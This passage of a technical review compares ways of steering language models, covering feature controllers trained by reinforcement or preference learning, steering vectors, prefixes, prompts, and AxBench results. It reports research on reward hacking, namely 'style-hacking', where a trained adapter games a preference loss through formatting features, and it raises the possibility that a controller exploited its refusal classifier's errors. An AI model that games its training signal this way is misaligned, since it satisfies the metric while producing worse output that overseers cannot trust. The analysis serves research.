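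PPO trains the policy. Its value function V reads the same vector as the controller, and with a final reward r each token's advantage is

Aₜ = r − V(xₜ)

In the baker's problem, the value function might predict 0.25 at the start and 0.7 after the model writes "48 −". If the answer is correct, the advantages at those points are 0.75 and 0.3. As with token control, choices that had no effect also get credit.

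### One strength for every feature

Cho and colleagues set the coefficient from the average size of activations on training examples that the model answered correctly. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the model scored 55.4 per cent with a coefficient of 50, 53.2 with 10 and 52.3 with 100. It scored about 52 without steering.

Features differ in how strongly they must be steered to change a model's behaviour. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tested 100 features of Gemma 2 2B that were active on safety-related prompts, and measured the smallest coefficient that raised the model's refusal rate by 10 points. For 88 of the features it ranged from 2 to 10, and the other 12 did not raise the rate by that much even at 20. Features with many similar neighbours in the dictionary tended to need smaller coefficients, with a modest correlation of −0.29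 for this model and a stronger one of −0.55 for the 9-billion-parameter version. If two decoder columns have a cosine similarity of 0.5, adding 4 units of one also adds 2 units in the direction of the other, so steering a feature also moves activations along its neighbours' directions, which adds to the effect.

A fixed coefficient is therefore too weak for some features and too strong for others. CRL can still work because the controller learns to pick features that are useful at that strength. When Cho and colleagues replaced the fixed coefficient with three rules that varied it by token, GSM8K accuracy fell from 55.7 per cent to between 40 and 42. But they made this change after training, so the experiment doesn't show that a controller trained to choose the strength from the start would fail to learn it.

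### How much of the gain comes from the features

The table gives the main single-layer results for CRL as percentages, averaged over three training runs. The best layer differs by task.

| Task | What a high score requires | Unsteered | With CRL | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Correct multiple-choice answers | 52.06 | 55.37 | 3.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Answers free of social stereotypes | 60.17 | 65.86 | 5.69 |
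| GSM8K | Correct answers to word problems | 54.62 | 55.65 | 1.03 |
| SimpleQA | Correct short factual answers | 3.78 | 4.00 | 0.22 |
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | 41.46 | 49.12 | 7.66 |
| XSTest | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | 86.35 | 87.62 | 1.27 |

Most of the gain on MMLU comes from formatting. The unsteered model sometimes replies with an asterisk or a blank space instead of A, B, C or D. In a separate comparison, Cho and colleagues restricted the model's output to those four letters, which raised its score from 51.5 to 55.19 per cent. CRL reached 55.55, which leaves only 0.36 points to attribute to the features. MMLU also needs just one token per answer, so it doesn't test control over a sequence.

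The HarmBench result has a different weakness. The same classifier identified refusals during training and scored the final test, so the controller may have learned to exploit the classifier's errors. Cho and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. As partial evidence against it, they note that amplifying random features, which involves no training on the classifier, raised the score only to 45.35.

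Another baseline, which always amplifies the most active feature, weakens the case for learning on HarmBench. It scored 48.03 per cent, only 1.09 points below the trained controller, whose results varied by 1.59 points between runs. A developer could therefore get most of the HarmBench gain without training a policy. On BBQ the same rule scored 59.94, slightly worse than no steering, so the trained policy clearly helped there. Without the mask, the trained policy scored 62.55, so the mask contributed more than half of its gain on BBQ.

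GSM8K is the best test of long sequences of choices because its answers can run to 1,024 tokens, and the gain there was one point. Cho and colleagues also report the entropy of the controller's choices. Assuming natural logarithms, it is equivalent to an even spread over about 800 features on GSM8K and about 19 on HarmBench. Someone could read through 19 features in a few minutes, but not 800, and the labels may be poor guides to what the features do.

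A policy trained for one task can reduce performance on another. Cho and colleagues report that attaching the MMLU controller lowered the model's GSM8K score by 10.3 points, to 31.0 per cent. This implies an unsteered score of 41.3, but their main results give 54.6 for the same model. The choice of intervention layer cannot affect an unsteered score, so the two evaluations probably used different settings. The variable-strength rules also scored about 41 on GSM8K, so different evaluation settings may explain part of their apparent failure too.

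### Acting at many layers

CRL does much better on HarmBench when it acts at many layers at once, scoring 87.14 per cent compared with 49.12 for a single layer. Cho and colleagues still use the single-layer version for their main results because its log records one feature at one layer for each token. With interventions at many layers, a feature added at an early layer changes the activations that later interventions act on. The log would still be complete, but it would be much harder to tell which entry caused a refusal.

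They describe the 38-point difference as a trade-off for clean attribution. The difference also has to be checked against behaviour on harmless requests, because a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent on HarmBench. The single-layer HarmBench controller passed such a test, scoring 86.35 on XSTest, the same as the unsteered model. The multi-layer version scored 89.84, but CRL trains a separate policy for each task, so that score came from a controller trained to avoid needless refusals rather than the HarmBench one.

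Cho and colleagues let the controller pick several features per token at one layer, relaxed the mask and encouraged more exploration. Together, these changes raised the HarmBench score by 4.2 points but lowered MMLU by 3.2 points and XSTest by 0.7.

### An adapter trained on preferences

Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), the method of Ferrao and colleagues, adjusts many features at every token and chooses a strength for each. Its controller, called an adapter, is a single layer with weights G and biases g. It computes one number per feature from the residual stream x:

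z = Gx + g

vᵢ = sign(zᵢ) · max(|zᵢ| − τᵢ, 0)

The adapter also learns the threshold τᵢ, which z must exceed in magnitude to change the feature. With a threshold of 0.1, a z of 0.4 amplifies the feature by 0.3, a z of −0.25 suppresses it by 0.15, and a z of 0.05 leaves it alone. The adapter adds v to the SAE's feature activations and sets any negative result to zero, so suppression can switch a feature off but not reverse it. The method then decodes the result and adds back the part of the original stream that the SAE failed to reconstruct.

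Despite its name, FSRL involves no trial and error. The base model writes nothing during training. The adapter learns from UltraFeedback, a fixed collection of prompts x, each with a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻. The training method, SimPO, compares the average log-probability per token that the steered model gives to the two answers. Writing |y| for the length of an answer, the loss is

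−log σ( (β/|y⁺|) log p(y⁺ | x) − (β/|y⁻|) log p(y⁻ | x) − γ ) + α Σᵢ |vᵢ|

where σ is the logistic function. Ferrao and colleagues set β to 10 and the margin γ to 5. To meet the margin, the tokens of the preferred answer must be about 1.65 times as probable as those of the rejected one, taking the geometric mean over each answer. The last term charges the adapter for the total size of its changes, which encourages it to leave most features alone. After training, it changed an average of 95 of about 65,000 features per token in Gemma 2 2B, and 58 of about 16,000 in the 9-billion-parameter version.

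SimPO has no KL penalty, and its loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two answers. The loss can fall even if the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further. The loss doesn't directly require the model to keep writing well.

### The equivalence to a low-rank update

Ferrao and colleagues argue that FSRL can in principle do much of what LoRA does, even though it leaves the weights alone. Consider changes in x small enough that no feature crosses its threshold. Let D be the SAE's decoder matrix, and let M be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every feature the adapter is changing and a 0 for the rest. The steered stream is then

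x′ = x + DMGx + c

with c constant. If a later part of the model multiplies the stream by a weight matrix W, the result is

Wx′ = (W + WDMG)x + Wc

Adding WDMG to an unsteered model's weights, along with a bias, would give the same output. The rank of WDMG, which is the number of independent directions in its output, is at most the number of features in use. With 95 features and a stream of 2,304 numbers, the update is low-rank, as in LoRA. LoRA's update is the same for every input, but M changes whenever a feature crosses its threshold, so FSRL can in effect apply different updates to different tokens.

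Given enough rank, LoRA can provably turn one model into any other of the same architecture. This result applies only partly to FSRL, because it may require changes at every layer and FSRL's adapter acts at only one. The layers before it stay unchanged, and all later layers receive changes derived from the same matrix DMG. The adapter also reads only that layer, so it must treat two contexts alike if they produce the same activation there. The derivation omits the residual connections and the rule against negative activations.

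Single-layer adapters lowered the preference loss about as far as full fine-tuning. On the 2-billion-parameter model, the adapter lowered the loss from 6.99 to 2.58, while full fine-tuning with SimPO lowered it to 2.19. On the larger model, the adapter reached 2.46 and a publicly available SimPO model reached 2.74. The best fixed vector built from average differences between preferred and rejected answers reached only 5.39 on the smaller model. Ferrao and colleagues conclude that a fixed vector lacks the capacity for this task, but they computed theirs by subtraction, and a trained one might have done better.

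### Style-hacking

To find out how the adapter lowered the loss, Ferrao and colleagues had a language model sort the SAE's features by their labels. Alignment features concern topics such as ethics, safety and honesty, while style features concern presentation, such as punctuation, lists and code layout. In the smaller model, the adapter reduced the alignment features' share of all active features by 44 per cent and raised the style features' share by 155 per cent, from 19 to about 50 per cent. In the larger model, the alignment share fell by 54 per cent and the style share rose by 256 per cent.

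A feature can be active without affecting the result, so Ferrao and colleagues also disabled parts of the trained adapter. Disabling its changes to alignment features raised the smaller model's loss from 2.58 to 2.63, while disabling its changes to style features raised the loss to 5.12. In the larger model, the loss rose from 2.46 to 2.67 without the alignment changes and to 3.21 without the style changes. Classification errors are unlikely to explain the difference. Even when they assumed that every feature wrongly placed in a category had no effect, the average style feature mattered about 22 times as much as the average alignment feature in the smaller model and three times as much in the larger one.

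They call this style-hacking, a form of reward hacking in which the controller improves presentation, which the preference data favour, instead of content. They then trained new adapters that could not use any style feature. The table compares the results. AlpacaEval gives the length-adjusted percentage of answers that a judging model prefers to a reference model's. TruthfulQA tests whether a model favours true statements over common misconceptions.

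| Model | Adapter | Preference loss | AlpacaEval | GSM8K | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 6.99 | 8.48 | 53.45 | 55.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Standard | 2.58 | 0.98 | 7.05 | 56.10 |
| Gemma 2 2B | No style features | 3.90 | 2.93 | 1.97 | 60.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B | None | 6.09 | 34.71 | 75.73 | 61.02 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Standard | 2.46 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 62.08 |
| Gemma 2 9B | No style features | 2.62 | 5.57 | 18.57 | 62.80 |

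The standard adapters ruined the models' writing. When asked for actors who started on Broadway, one steered model ran its words together, scattered bold markers through the text and switched into other alphabets. Scores fell sharply on the two tests that require the model to write. The TruthfulQA scores held up because the version in the table, like the preference loss, only compares the probabilities of supplied answers.

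This interface makes it possible to remove a suspicious group of features, but removing style features raised the larger model's win rate only from 0.20 to 5.57 per cent, far below the original 34.71 per cent. The model's loss rose only from 2.46 to 2.62, so the adapter found other features that satisfied the training objective almost as well and still produced poor text.

Ferrao and colleagues suspect another possible cause, the lack of a KL penalty, which would have limited how far the adapter could push the model from its usual writing. SimPO with full fine-tuning also cut the smaller model's GSM8K score to 4.40, so that collapse is not specific to features. An earlier version of the adapter reached almost the same loss, 2.60, but kept a GSM8K score of 44.05. It changed 360 features per token instead of 95, used a different SAE and allowed negative activations. With so many differences,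 the reason for the higher score is unclear, but changing fewer features evidently doesn't guarantee a gentler intervention.

Preference data can favour style without ruining the output. In *DSPA*, Wedgwood, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) built a controller from the same kind of preference pairs without training a policy. For each feature prominent in a prompt, they calculated which other features are more active in preferred answers and which are more active in rejected ones. For a new prompt, the method uses the prominent features to look up which features are associated with rejected answers, and weakens those only at tokens where they are already active.

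Wedgwood and colleagues also found that the features involved mostly concerned style and the organisation of text. Yet their method raised Gemma 2 9B's score on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, from 4.39 to 5.02, while its AlpacaEval win rate fell only from 21.1 to 20.0 per cent. The base models were fine-tuned differently from FSRL's, so the absolute scores are not comparable. The text was most likely better than FSRL's because their method weakens existing features by a limited amount, while FSRL's adapter can switch on inactive features and amplify them heavily. Adapting to the prompt also mattered, since weakening or amplifying one fixed set of features lowered the MT-Bench score slightly and the win rate to 13.6 per cent.

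### Missing, mixed and divided concepts

A controller can only select features that are in the SAE's dictionary, and SAE training doesn't ensure that these cover every concept a task needs. Cho and colleagues attribute CRL's gain of only 0.22 points on SimpleQA to poor coverage of factual recall. But the base model may not have learned most of the answers, in which case a better dictionary wouldn't help.

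Missing concepts are a greater problem for CRL than for FSRL. The SAE for Gemma 2 2B has far more decoder columns than the residual stream has dimensions, so combinations of features can produce almost any direction. An adapter that mixes 95 features can approximate a missing concept, although the feature labels in the log will be unrelated to it. A controller limited to one feature per token has to use the closest available feature.

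A feature can also have several meanings. Ferrao and colleagues found that style features accounted for 46 per cent of total feature activation when the smaller model worked on GSM8K, compared with 16 per cent in the larger one. This may explain why barring them hurt the smaller model's arithmetic further but partly restored the larger model's. Their definition of style also included symbols and code formatting, so some of the barred features may have been useful for writing equations. Either way, a developer who removes features by label can remove abilities that the label doesn't mention.

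SAEs also tend to divide one concept among several features. In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) studied the common practice of ranking features by how differently they respond to good and bad examples, then steering with the top 100 or so. Some sets that kept the top 50 and drew the other 50 at random from ranks 50 to 150 worked better than the top 100. They instead took fewer top features and added the nearest neighbours of each at reduced strength. This raised the success rate of one detoxification method from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent with Llama 2 7B, while the improvements for Gemma 2 2B were mostly around one point. When a concept is divided among features, a single choice by a controller like CRL may amplify only part of what the task needs.

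### Choosing features by their effect

The main reply to these objections is that people have been choosing the wrong features. Labels usually describe the text on which a feature is active, but a feature that detects a topic may not cause the model to write about it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) therefore distinguishes input features, which respond to particular words, from output features, which make particular words more likely.

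Their test for an output feature takes little computation. They multiply the feature's decoder column by the matrix that the model uses to produce logits, which gives a list of the 20 tokens the feature favours most. Then they give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience," and amplify the feature strongly. If p is the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list, r its rank in the vocabulary and |V| the size of the vocabulary, the output score is the increase in

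(1 − r/|V|) · p

caused by the intervention. A score near 1 means that the feature reliably produces one of its favoured words.

Two features of Gemma 2 2B illustrate the difference between input and output features. A feature in layer 8 responds to the word "primary" but has an output score of only 0.000005. Amplifying it had no visible effect at first, then made the model repeat "school". A feature in layer 22 promotes the word "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it by a suitable amount led the model to write a sensible sentence about a girl's hair. Input features are concentrated in the first half of the model and output features in the last third. Dropping every feature with an output score below 0.01 removes about 60 per cent of them.

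Arad and colleagues applied this filter to AxBench, a benchmark on which simpler steering methods had beaten SAEs. The benchmark rates from 0 to 2 how well a text includes a requested concept while remaining fluent and relevant. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, steering with features that scored at least 0.1 averaged 0.546, close to LoRA's 0.602 but well below prompting's 1.075.

They describe the improvement as two- to threefold, based on the 0.191 that AxBench originally reported for SAEs. But their own unfiltered run scored 0.293, so the filter multiplied the score by about 1.9. At layer 31, it raised the score from 0.387 to 0.470. When a concept's assigned feature fails the test, the filter removes that concept from the average rather than finding a better feature, whereas the scores for LoRA and prompting cover all the concepts. Part of the improvement therefore comes from excluding concepts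 for which the dictionary had nothing suitable.

*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) also improves the labels. It matches features to the tags that users attach to posts on Stack Exchange, then applies the output score and keeps the 50 best feature-tag pairs. It also chooses a separate strength for each feature. These changes brought SAE steering close to LoRA on AxBench, though still behind prompting. Like the filter, the procedure finds concepts that the dictionary can control well, which is easier than controlling a concept chosen in advance.

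Filtering by effect could help a learned controller by leaving it fewer features to explore. But the output score is a narrow test of usefulness because it measures only whether a feature promotes its own list of words. In the baker's problem, the useful feature might be one that makes the model check whether it has answered the question. Such a feature could sit in the middle layers, where Arad and colleagues found low scores of both kinds, and the filter would probably discard it. Training on the task's own reward avoids this problem because the controller can learn to use any feature that improves the answer, whatever words it promotes.

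## What each interface can make the model do

A controller can fall short because no setting of its interface produces the wanted behaviour, or because training doesn't find a setting that does. Benchmark scores don't distinguish between these causes. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether any text prompt of reasonable length gets a transformer's loss on a task below a given level, so no known method solves every case efficiently. This holds even if the task is a single question and answer. The proof uses transformers specially built to encode logic puzzles, so good prompts for ordinary models may be much easier to find. Still, a failed search is weak evidence that no good prompt exists.

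### Inclusions that hold exactly

Any text prompt can be written as a soft prompt of the same length by setting each row to the embedding of the matching token. Some soft prompts match no text prompt, because their rows don't have to be token embeddings. Prefixes are even more expressive than soft prompts, as Petrov, Torr and Bibi explain in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023).

*Prefix-Tuning* (2021) had already proposed the same order and reported that performance dropped significantly when only the embeddings were trainable. Scores rose with prefix length up to 200 positions for summarisation and 10 for describing tables, then fell slightly. A longer prefix has more possible settings, so the fall is probably due to training rather than expressivity.

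Adding a steering vector can likewise make the model do anything that amplifying one SAE feature can, if both controllers act at the same layer and equally often. Amplifying a feature adds a vector in one of the dictionary's 16,384 directions at that layer, while a steering vector can point in any direction.

Soft prompts and steering vectors can't be ranked by how many numbers they contain (46,080 for a 20-row soft prompt and 2,304 for a steering vector), because a soft prompt acts only through attention, while a steering vector acts directly on the residual stream. Steering can reproduce any 20-row soft prompt if the input begins with 20 placeholder tokens and the controller can add a different vector to each one before the first layer.

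If only the output matters, next-token control includes all the other interfaces. Suppose that some other intervention changes the logits for the next token from z to z*. A bias of

δ = z* − z

has exactly the same effect, and a new bias at every token reproduces the whole distribution of answers. A new steering vector after the last layer at every token can likewise reproduce the effect of any prompt, since the logits depend only on the stream at that point.

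But the controller has to compute the bias itself. In the baker's problem, to copy the effect of the prompt "subtract the rolls sold", it would have to predict at every token how the base model would have responded to that prompt. This could take a network about as capable as the base model. A small controller may therefore achieve more with a less expressive interface that leaves most of the computation to the base model.

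### A prefix inside one attention head

Petrov and colleagues also identify something that no prompt or prefix can do within a single attention head. If sⱼ is the score from comparing the query with token j's key, and vⱼ is the token's value, the attention weights and the head's output are

αⱼ = exp sⱼ / Σᵣ exp sᵣ

o = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ

A prefix position with score s_p and value v_p adds one term to the denominator. If it takes a share a of the attention, the new weights and output are

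αⱼ′ = (1 − a) αⱼ

o′ = (1 − a) o + a v_p

A prefix shrinks all the original attention weights by the same factor. If the head gives two tokens weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a prefix that takes half the attention reduces these to 0.35 and 0.15, so their ratio is still 7 to 3. With a longer prefix, a is its total share of the attention and v_p is the weighted average of its values.

This matters when a task requires the head to read a different token. Suppose the two tokens have values 10 and 20, and the head weights them 0.7 and 0.3, so it outputs 13. The task needs weights of 0.2 and 0.8, which would give 18. A prefix with half the attention and a value of 23 produces the correct output, since 0.5 × 13 + 0.5 × 23 = 18. If the next problem has the same scores but the values are swapped, the head outputs 17 without the prefix and 20 with it, but the task needs 12. No other prefix can get both problems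 right either. If a is the prefix's share of the attention, subtracting the two requirements gives (1 − a) × 4 = −6, so the prefix would need an impossible 250 per cent of the attention.

Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts and prefixes can bring out or combine skills a model learned in pretraining, but cannot teach it a task that needs new attention patterns. They find that fine-tuning the same number of parameters can be enough to learn such a task, so the limit doesn't come from the prefix having too few parameters.

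The calculation assumes that the scores stay fixed. This is true in the first layer, where the queries and keys of the original tokens come straight from their embeddings. But the prefix changes what that layer adds to the stream, and the next layer computes its queries and keys from the result. There, the difference between two tokens' scores is proportional to

q · (k₁ − k₂)

Even if the prefix shifts both keys equally, it can shift the query q, which can change this difference. A change of about 1.7 is enough to swap weights of 0.7 and 0.3. A prefix can therefore alter relative attention from the second layer onwards, though only indirectly.

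Experiments in *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) support this. Prefixes changed the attention patterns of language models significantly, and longer prefixes changed them more. Some of the change may be attention going to the prefix itself. The prefixes also performed badly, so changing the attention pattern is evidently not enough to learn a task.

### Universality proofs

Other theorems seem to contradict this limit. Petrov and colleagues themselves construct a transformer that can produce any sequence of a given length from a single vector that stores the answer. With ten tokens numbered from 1, the sequence 4, 1, 8 is stored as (0.3, 0, 0.7), and the network decodes one number at each step. In a second construction, one vector determines the reply to every one-token question. With ten tokens, there are ten billion ways to assign the replies, but a one-token text prompt could select at most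 ten of them.

Later proofs cover broader classes of functions. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang et al., 2023) shows that some sufficiently strong transformer can approximate any function in such a class, given the right prompt. *Prompting a pretrained transformer can be a universal approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) gives a related result.

In these proofs, the mathematician chooses a transformer that works like an interpreter, and the prompt is the program it runs. A developer has to work with an existing model, which may not have learned to run the required program.

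*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) describes a limit on prompting for an ideal pretrained model, which uses the prompt as evidence about which of its training tasks it has been given. If such a model is trained only on coins that land heads either 20 or 80 per cent of the time, its predicted probability of heads is always a weighted average of the two. No sequence of flips in the prompt can raise that prediction to 95 per cent, but changing the weights can. Language models are trained on far more varied data, so it is much harder to tell in advance which tasks a prompt can't make them do.

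### What short text prompts can reach

In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava and colleagues treated prompting as a control theory problem. According to Yu and colleagues, Bhargava's group asked whether prompts of at most k tokens can move the model's output distribution closer to a target.

If the model always picks its most likely token, each prompt leads to one answer, so text prompts of m tokens can reach at most Vᵐ answers, where V is the size of the vocabulary. When Petrov and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B each of its 32,000 tokens as a prompt, they got 24,426 different completions. By varying a single soft-prompt vector, they got 46,812 different ten-token completions, more than one-token text prompts could produce, and their search was not exhaustive.

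The limit is tighter when one prompt has to serve many questions. With a vocabulary of V tokens, a hundred questions with one-token answers have V¹⁰⁰ possible answer keys, but there are only V²⁰ prompts of 20 tokens. Yu and colleagues prove a stronger result, that for some sets of questions no transformer can reach every answer key to within a given loss, even if the prompt can be much longer than all the answers together, growing as a fixed power of their length. Soft prompts don't have this limit, since suitable ones can make a transformer memorise any finite set of answers. However, most of the possible answer keys are arbitrary, while a useful task usually has some regularity that the base model already knows, so the theorem doesn't show how many useful tasks are out of reach.

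Yu and colleagues also find that prompts can be too short or too long. If a model cannot do a long task unaided, a prompt much shorter than the task will, with high probability, not enable it to, because the prompt has little influence on the later part of the output. If the prompt is much longer than the task, the model tends to copy the same text from it for every question with the same length and last token. Prompts whose length is proportional to that of the answers avoid both problems. These results are theoretical, with only small experiments to support them.

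### Steered states that no prompt produces

Steering can put a model into internal states that no text prompt produces. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves this using an earlier result that different prompts almost always lead to different activations. A model with a limited context has finitely many possible prompts, so the states they produce at any layer are separate points in a continuous space. Adding a steering vector moves the state off its point, and the probability that it lands exactly on another one is zero.

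The proof covers random vectors and vectors made by averaging the differences between at least two examples with a behaviour and two without it. Someone could design a vector to match another prompt's state exactly, but the states at the next token would differ with probability 1. In tests on three small models, an algorithm that recovers prompts from their activations worked on ordinary activations but failed at the first token on steered ones. The nearest match was usually the original prompt.

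The theorem is about exact internal states, and many different states lead to the same text, so it doesn't show that steering can produce answers that prompting cannot. It applies equally to a steering vector a billionth of the usual length, which would almost never change a word of the answer. Mishra and colleagues leave for later work the more useful question of how close a prompt can get to a steered state.

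The proof also assumes that the set of prompts is countable, so it doesn't extend to soft prompts. Mishra and colleagues tried and failed to reproduce steered states using prefix tuning, but their search might have missed a solution.

### AxBench

Theory doesn't settle how the interfaces rank, so researchers have compared them experimentally. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a method can make Gemma 2 work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to ordinary requests. The concepts come from the labels of SAE features, with 500 for each of four layers (two in the 2-billion-parameter model and two in the 9-billion-parameter model).

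A language model grades each answer 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept (C), following the request (I) and fluency (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

Grades of 1, 2 and 2 give 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so an answer that mentions the bridge in every sentence but ignores the request scores zero.

Prompting clearly scored highest, with an average of 0.894, while LoRA scored 0.615. The best activation method was ReFT-r1, which trains a single vector to both produce and detect the concept, and it scored 0.543. Vectors built from average differences scored 0.239, and SAE features scored 0.165. Prompting also gained the most from the larger model, rising from about 0.7 to 1.07.

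Wu and colleagues attribute the poor SAE result partly to the labels, which often describe individual words and miss more abstract ideas. But choosing features with labelled examples, rather than by their labels, lowered the average slightly, to 0.157. Jørgensen and Hansen later brought SAE steering close to LoRA's performance with better selection and labels. They also found that features may not need to be very sparse to steer well.

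GPT-4o-mini wrote one prompt for each concept in this comparison. No one trained it for this task or picked the best of several prompts, whereas the steering methods could use the best of 14 strengths for each concept. Text prompts could therefore score higher than they did here.

### How steering caught up

HyperSteer (Sun, Baskaran and colleagues, 2025) is one of three later methods that make the intervention more adaptive. A second network, about as large as the base model, takes as input a description of the concept and the base model's activations on the user's request. It then produces one steering vector for the whole answer.

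Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, start from the observation that a prompt is itself a form of activation steering. Subtracting the activations without the prompt from those with it gives the vector that the prompt in effect adds at each token. These vectors were large at some tokens, such as the ends of sentences and points where the answer could go either way, and close to zero at others. Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), imitates this pattern with

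x′ = x + α · max(w · x + b, 0) · z

Here z is the direction, α is the overall strength, and w and b are trained to set the strength at each token from the activation x. This is close to the gated vector of Cai and colleagues, except for the rule that keeps the strength from going below zero. PSR can act at one layer or at all of them.

FLAS, the method that Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, propose, replaces the vector with a small network v that moves each activation in several steps:

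xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (T/N) · v(xₖ, tₖ, concept)

The default is three steps (N = 3), and the total time T sets the strength. The network recalculates the direction separately for every token after each step.

The table gives AxBench scores for concepts in the methods' training data. The test layer is layer 20, but the PSR version shown acts at every layer.

| Method | Intervention | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
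|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | One text prompt per concept | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Vector trained on example answers (Wu and colleagues) | Constant vector | 0.001 | 0.024 |
| SAE feature | Constant vector | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Average difference | Constant vector | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 | Constant vector | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| Vector trained to imitate prompting | Constant vector | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| HyperSteer | New vector for each request | 0.742 | 1.091 |
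| PSR | New strength at each token, all layers | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS | New vector at each token | 1.025 | 1.185 |

The five constant vectors use the same interface at the same layer, so the spread in their scores on the larger model, from 0.024 to 0.903, comes entirely from how researchers found them. Wu and colleagues trained a vector to make the example answers more likely, and it scored 0.001 on the smaller model, while Heyman and Vandeputte got 0.504 with much the same objective. The low scores in the original benchmark were therefore poor evidence about the limits of steering vectors.

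Adapting to the context also helps, though less consistently. HyperSteer scored 0.512 on the smaller model when its network received only the concept, and 0.742 when it also received the base model's activations. On the larger model, setting PSR's strength separately at each token made almost no difference at a single layer (0.900 against 0.903), but raised the score from 1.053 to 1.120 when PSR acted at all layers. PSR beat prompting because it included the concept more reliably, though on the smaller model its answers were noticeably less relevant to the request.

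A harder test uses concepts that the controller never saw in training. HyperSteer scored 0.608 and 0.934 on the two models, below prompting's 0.762 and 1.091. FLAS scored 1.015 and 1.113 with a single strength setting for all concepts, making it the first learned steering method to beat prompting on this test. With one step instead of three, FLAS scored 0.837 on the smaller model, still above prompting.

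The lead is clear on the smaller model but only 0.022 on the larger one. Jin and colleagues took the prompting scores from the HyperSteer paper and could not use the same unseen concepts, because AxBench has not published its list. When they tested FLAS on five sets of 100 concepts, its average on the smaller model ranged from 0.994 to 1.023. A difference of 0.022 could easily come from the choice of concepts, so the result for the larger model is best read as a tie.

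### Steering one token to match a prompt

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, work out when steering can do exactly what an added prompt token does in one attention head. Take the earlier head with values 10 and 20 and weights of 0.7 and 0.3, which correspond to exponentiated scores in the ratio 7 to 3. An added token with an exponentiated score of 10 and a value of 23 brings the output to

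(7 × 10 + 3 × 20 + 10 × 23) / 20 = 18

Steering can get the same result without the extra token by adding the extra token's contribution to the second token's. The second token's exponentiated score has to rise to 13 and its value to about 22.3, the weighted average of 20 and 23. The two original tokens then have weights of 0.35 and 0.65, so steering has changed their ratio, which a prefix cannot do in this head.

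The match requires some direction that changes how much attention the steered token receives without changing its value. If W_Q, W_K and W_V are the head's query, key and value matrices and h is the state of the token doing the reading, there has to be a vector z with

W_V z = 0 and (W_Q h) · (W_K z) ≠ 0

The steering vector is also specific to h. It works exactly for other states if their queries differ from the original only in directions that leave the relevant scores unchanged. For any other state, the error is at most proportional to its distance from the set of states where the vector works exactly. Longer prompts add more constraints on that set, and errors in OLMo 3 7B generally grew with the number of prompt or steered tokens. The theorem holds the other tokens' states fixed and covers only one attention head, so it doesn't prove that steering can replace a prompt in a whole model.

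Steering may not need to continue throughout the answer. Zhu and Zhu's method, Prefix Steering, adds an ordinary average-difference vector at the last token of the input and sometimes at the next four, then stops. Across four models and five tasks, it often kept most of the control of continuous steering, with less loss of accuracy on other questions. The effect could last through a long stretch of reasoning and still determine the format of the final answer.

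How steering compared with prompting depended on the task. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting a mathematical answer in a box, while steering gave stronger control over safety and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models tend to box mathematical answers, so the prompt for plain text had to counteract that tendency. Steering may therefore be most useful where a model tends not to follow instructions.

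### What AxBench leaves out

AxBench measures how well a method adds a concept to an answer, which is a narrow skill. The answers are at most 128 tokens long in the original version, each request stands alone, and both base models date from 2024. Solving a problem in several steps is very different, because a controller must decide when to intervene and an early mistake can ruin the result. Constant vectors came close to full fine-tuning on competition mathematics, so a method's AxBench score may be a weak predictor of its value for reasoning.

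The grading doesn't check facts either. In one example from Jin and colleagues, a user asks why stars are hard to see from a city, and the concept is numerical references. The FLAS answer attributes a count of 181,000 artificial lights to a US government agency and mentions $1,200 of environmental damage. These figures look invented, but the answer received full marks for following the request and an overall score of 1.2. The prompted answer, an ordinary explanation of light pollution, scored zero because it contained no numbers.

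Some instructions also contain details that a single direction cannot represent. Heyman and Vandeputte tested their method on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as writing a given number of sections. One vector for "several sections" doesn't distinguish two from three, while a prompt can specify either number by changing one word. On Gemma 2 9B, prompting followed 85.7 per cent of the formatting instructions and the best steering method followed 71.9 per cent. Results on the three other models were closer. When Heyman and Vandeputte left out instructions with such details, a version of PSR beat prompting on three of the four models.

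Combining the two interfaces worked better than using either alone. Phi-3 mini followed 72.5 per cent of the instructions with prompting, 62.8 per cent with single-layer PSR, and 89.8 per cent with both. The text can specify the details, and the vector can make the model more likely to comply. The interfaces evidently have different strengths in practice, even where one could in principle imitate the other.

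AxBench also covers only three of the five interfaces. It has no soft prompts and no controller that changes next-token probabilities, and its text prompts don't come from a trained policy.

### An experiment to settle the ranking

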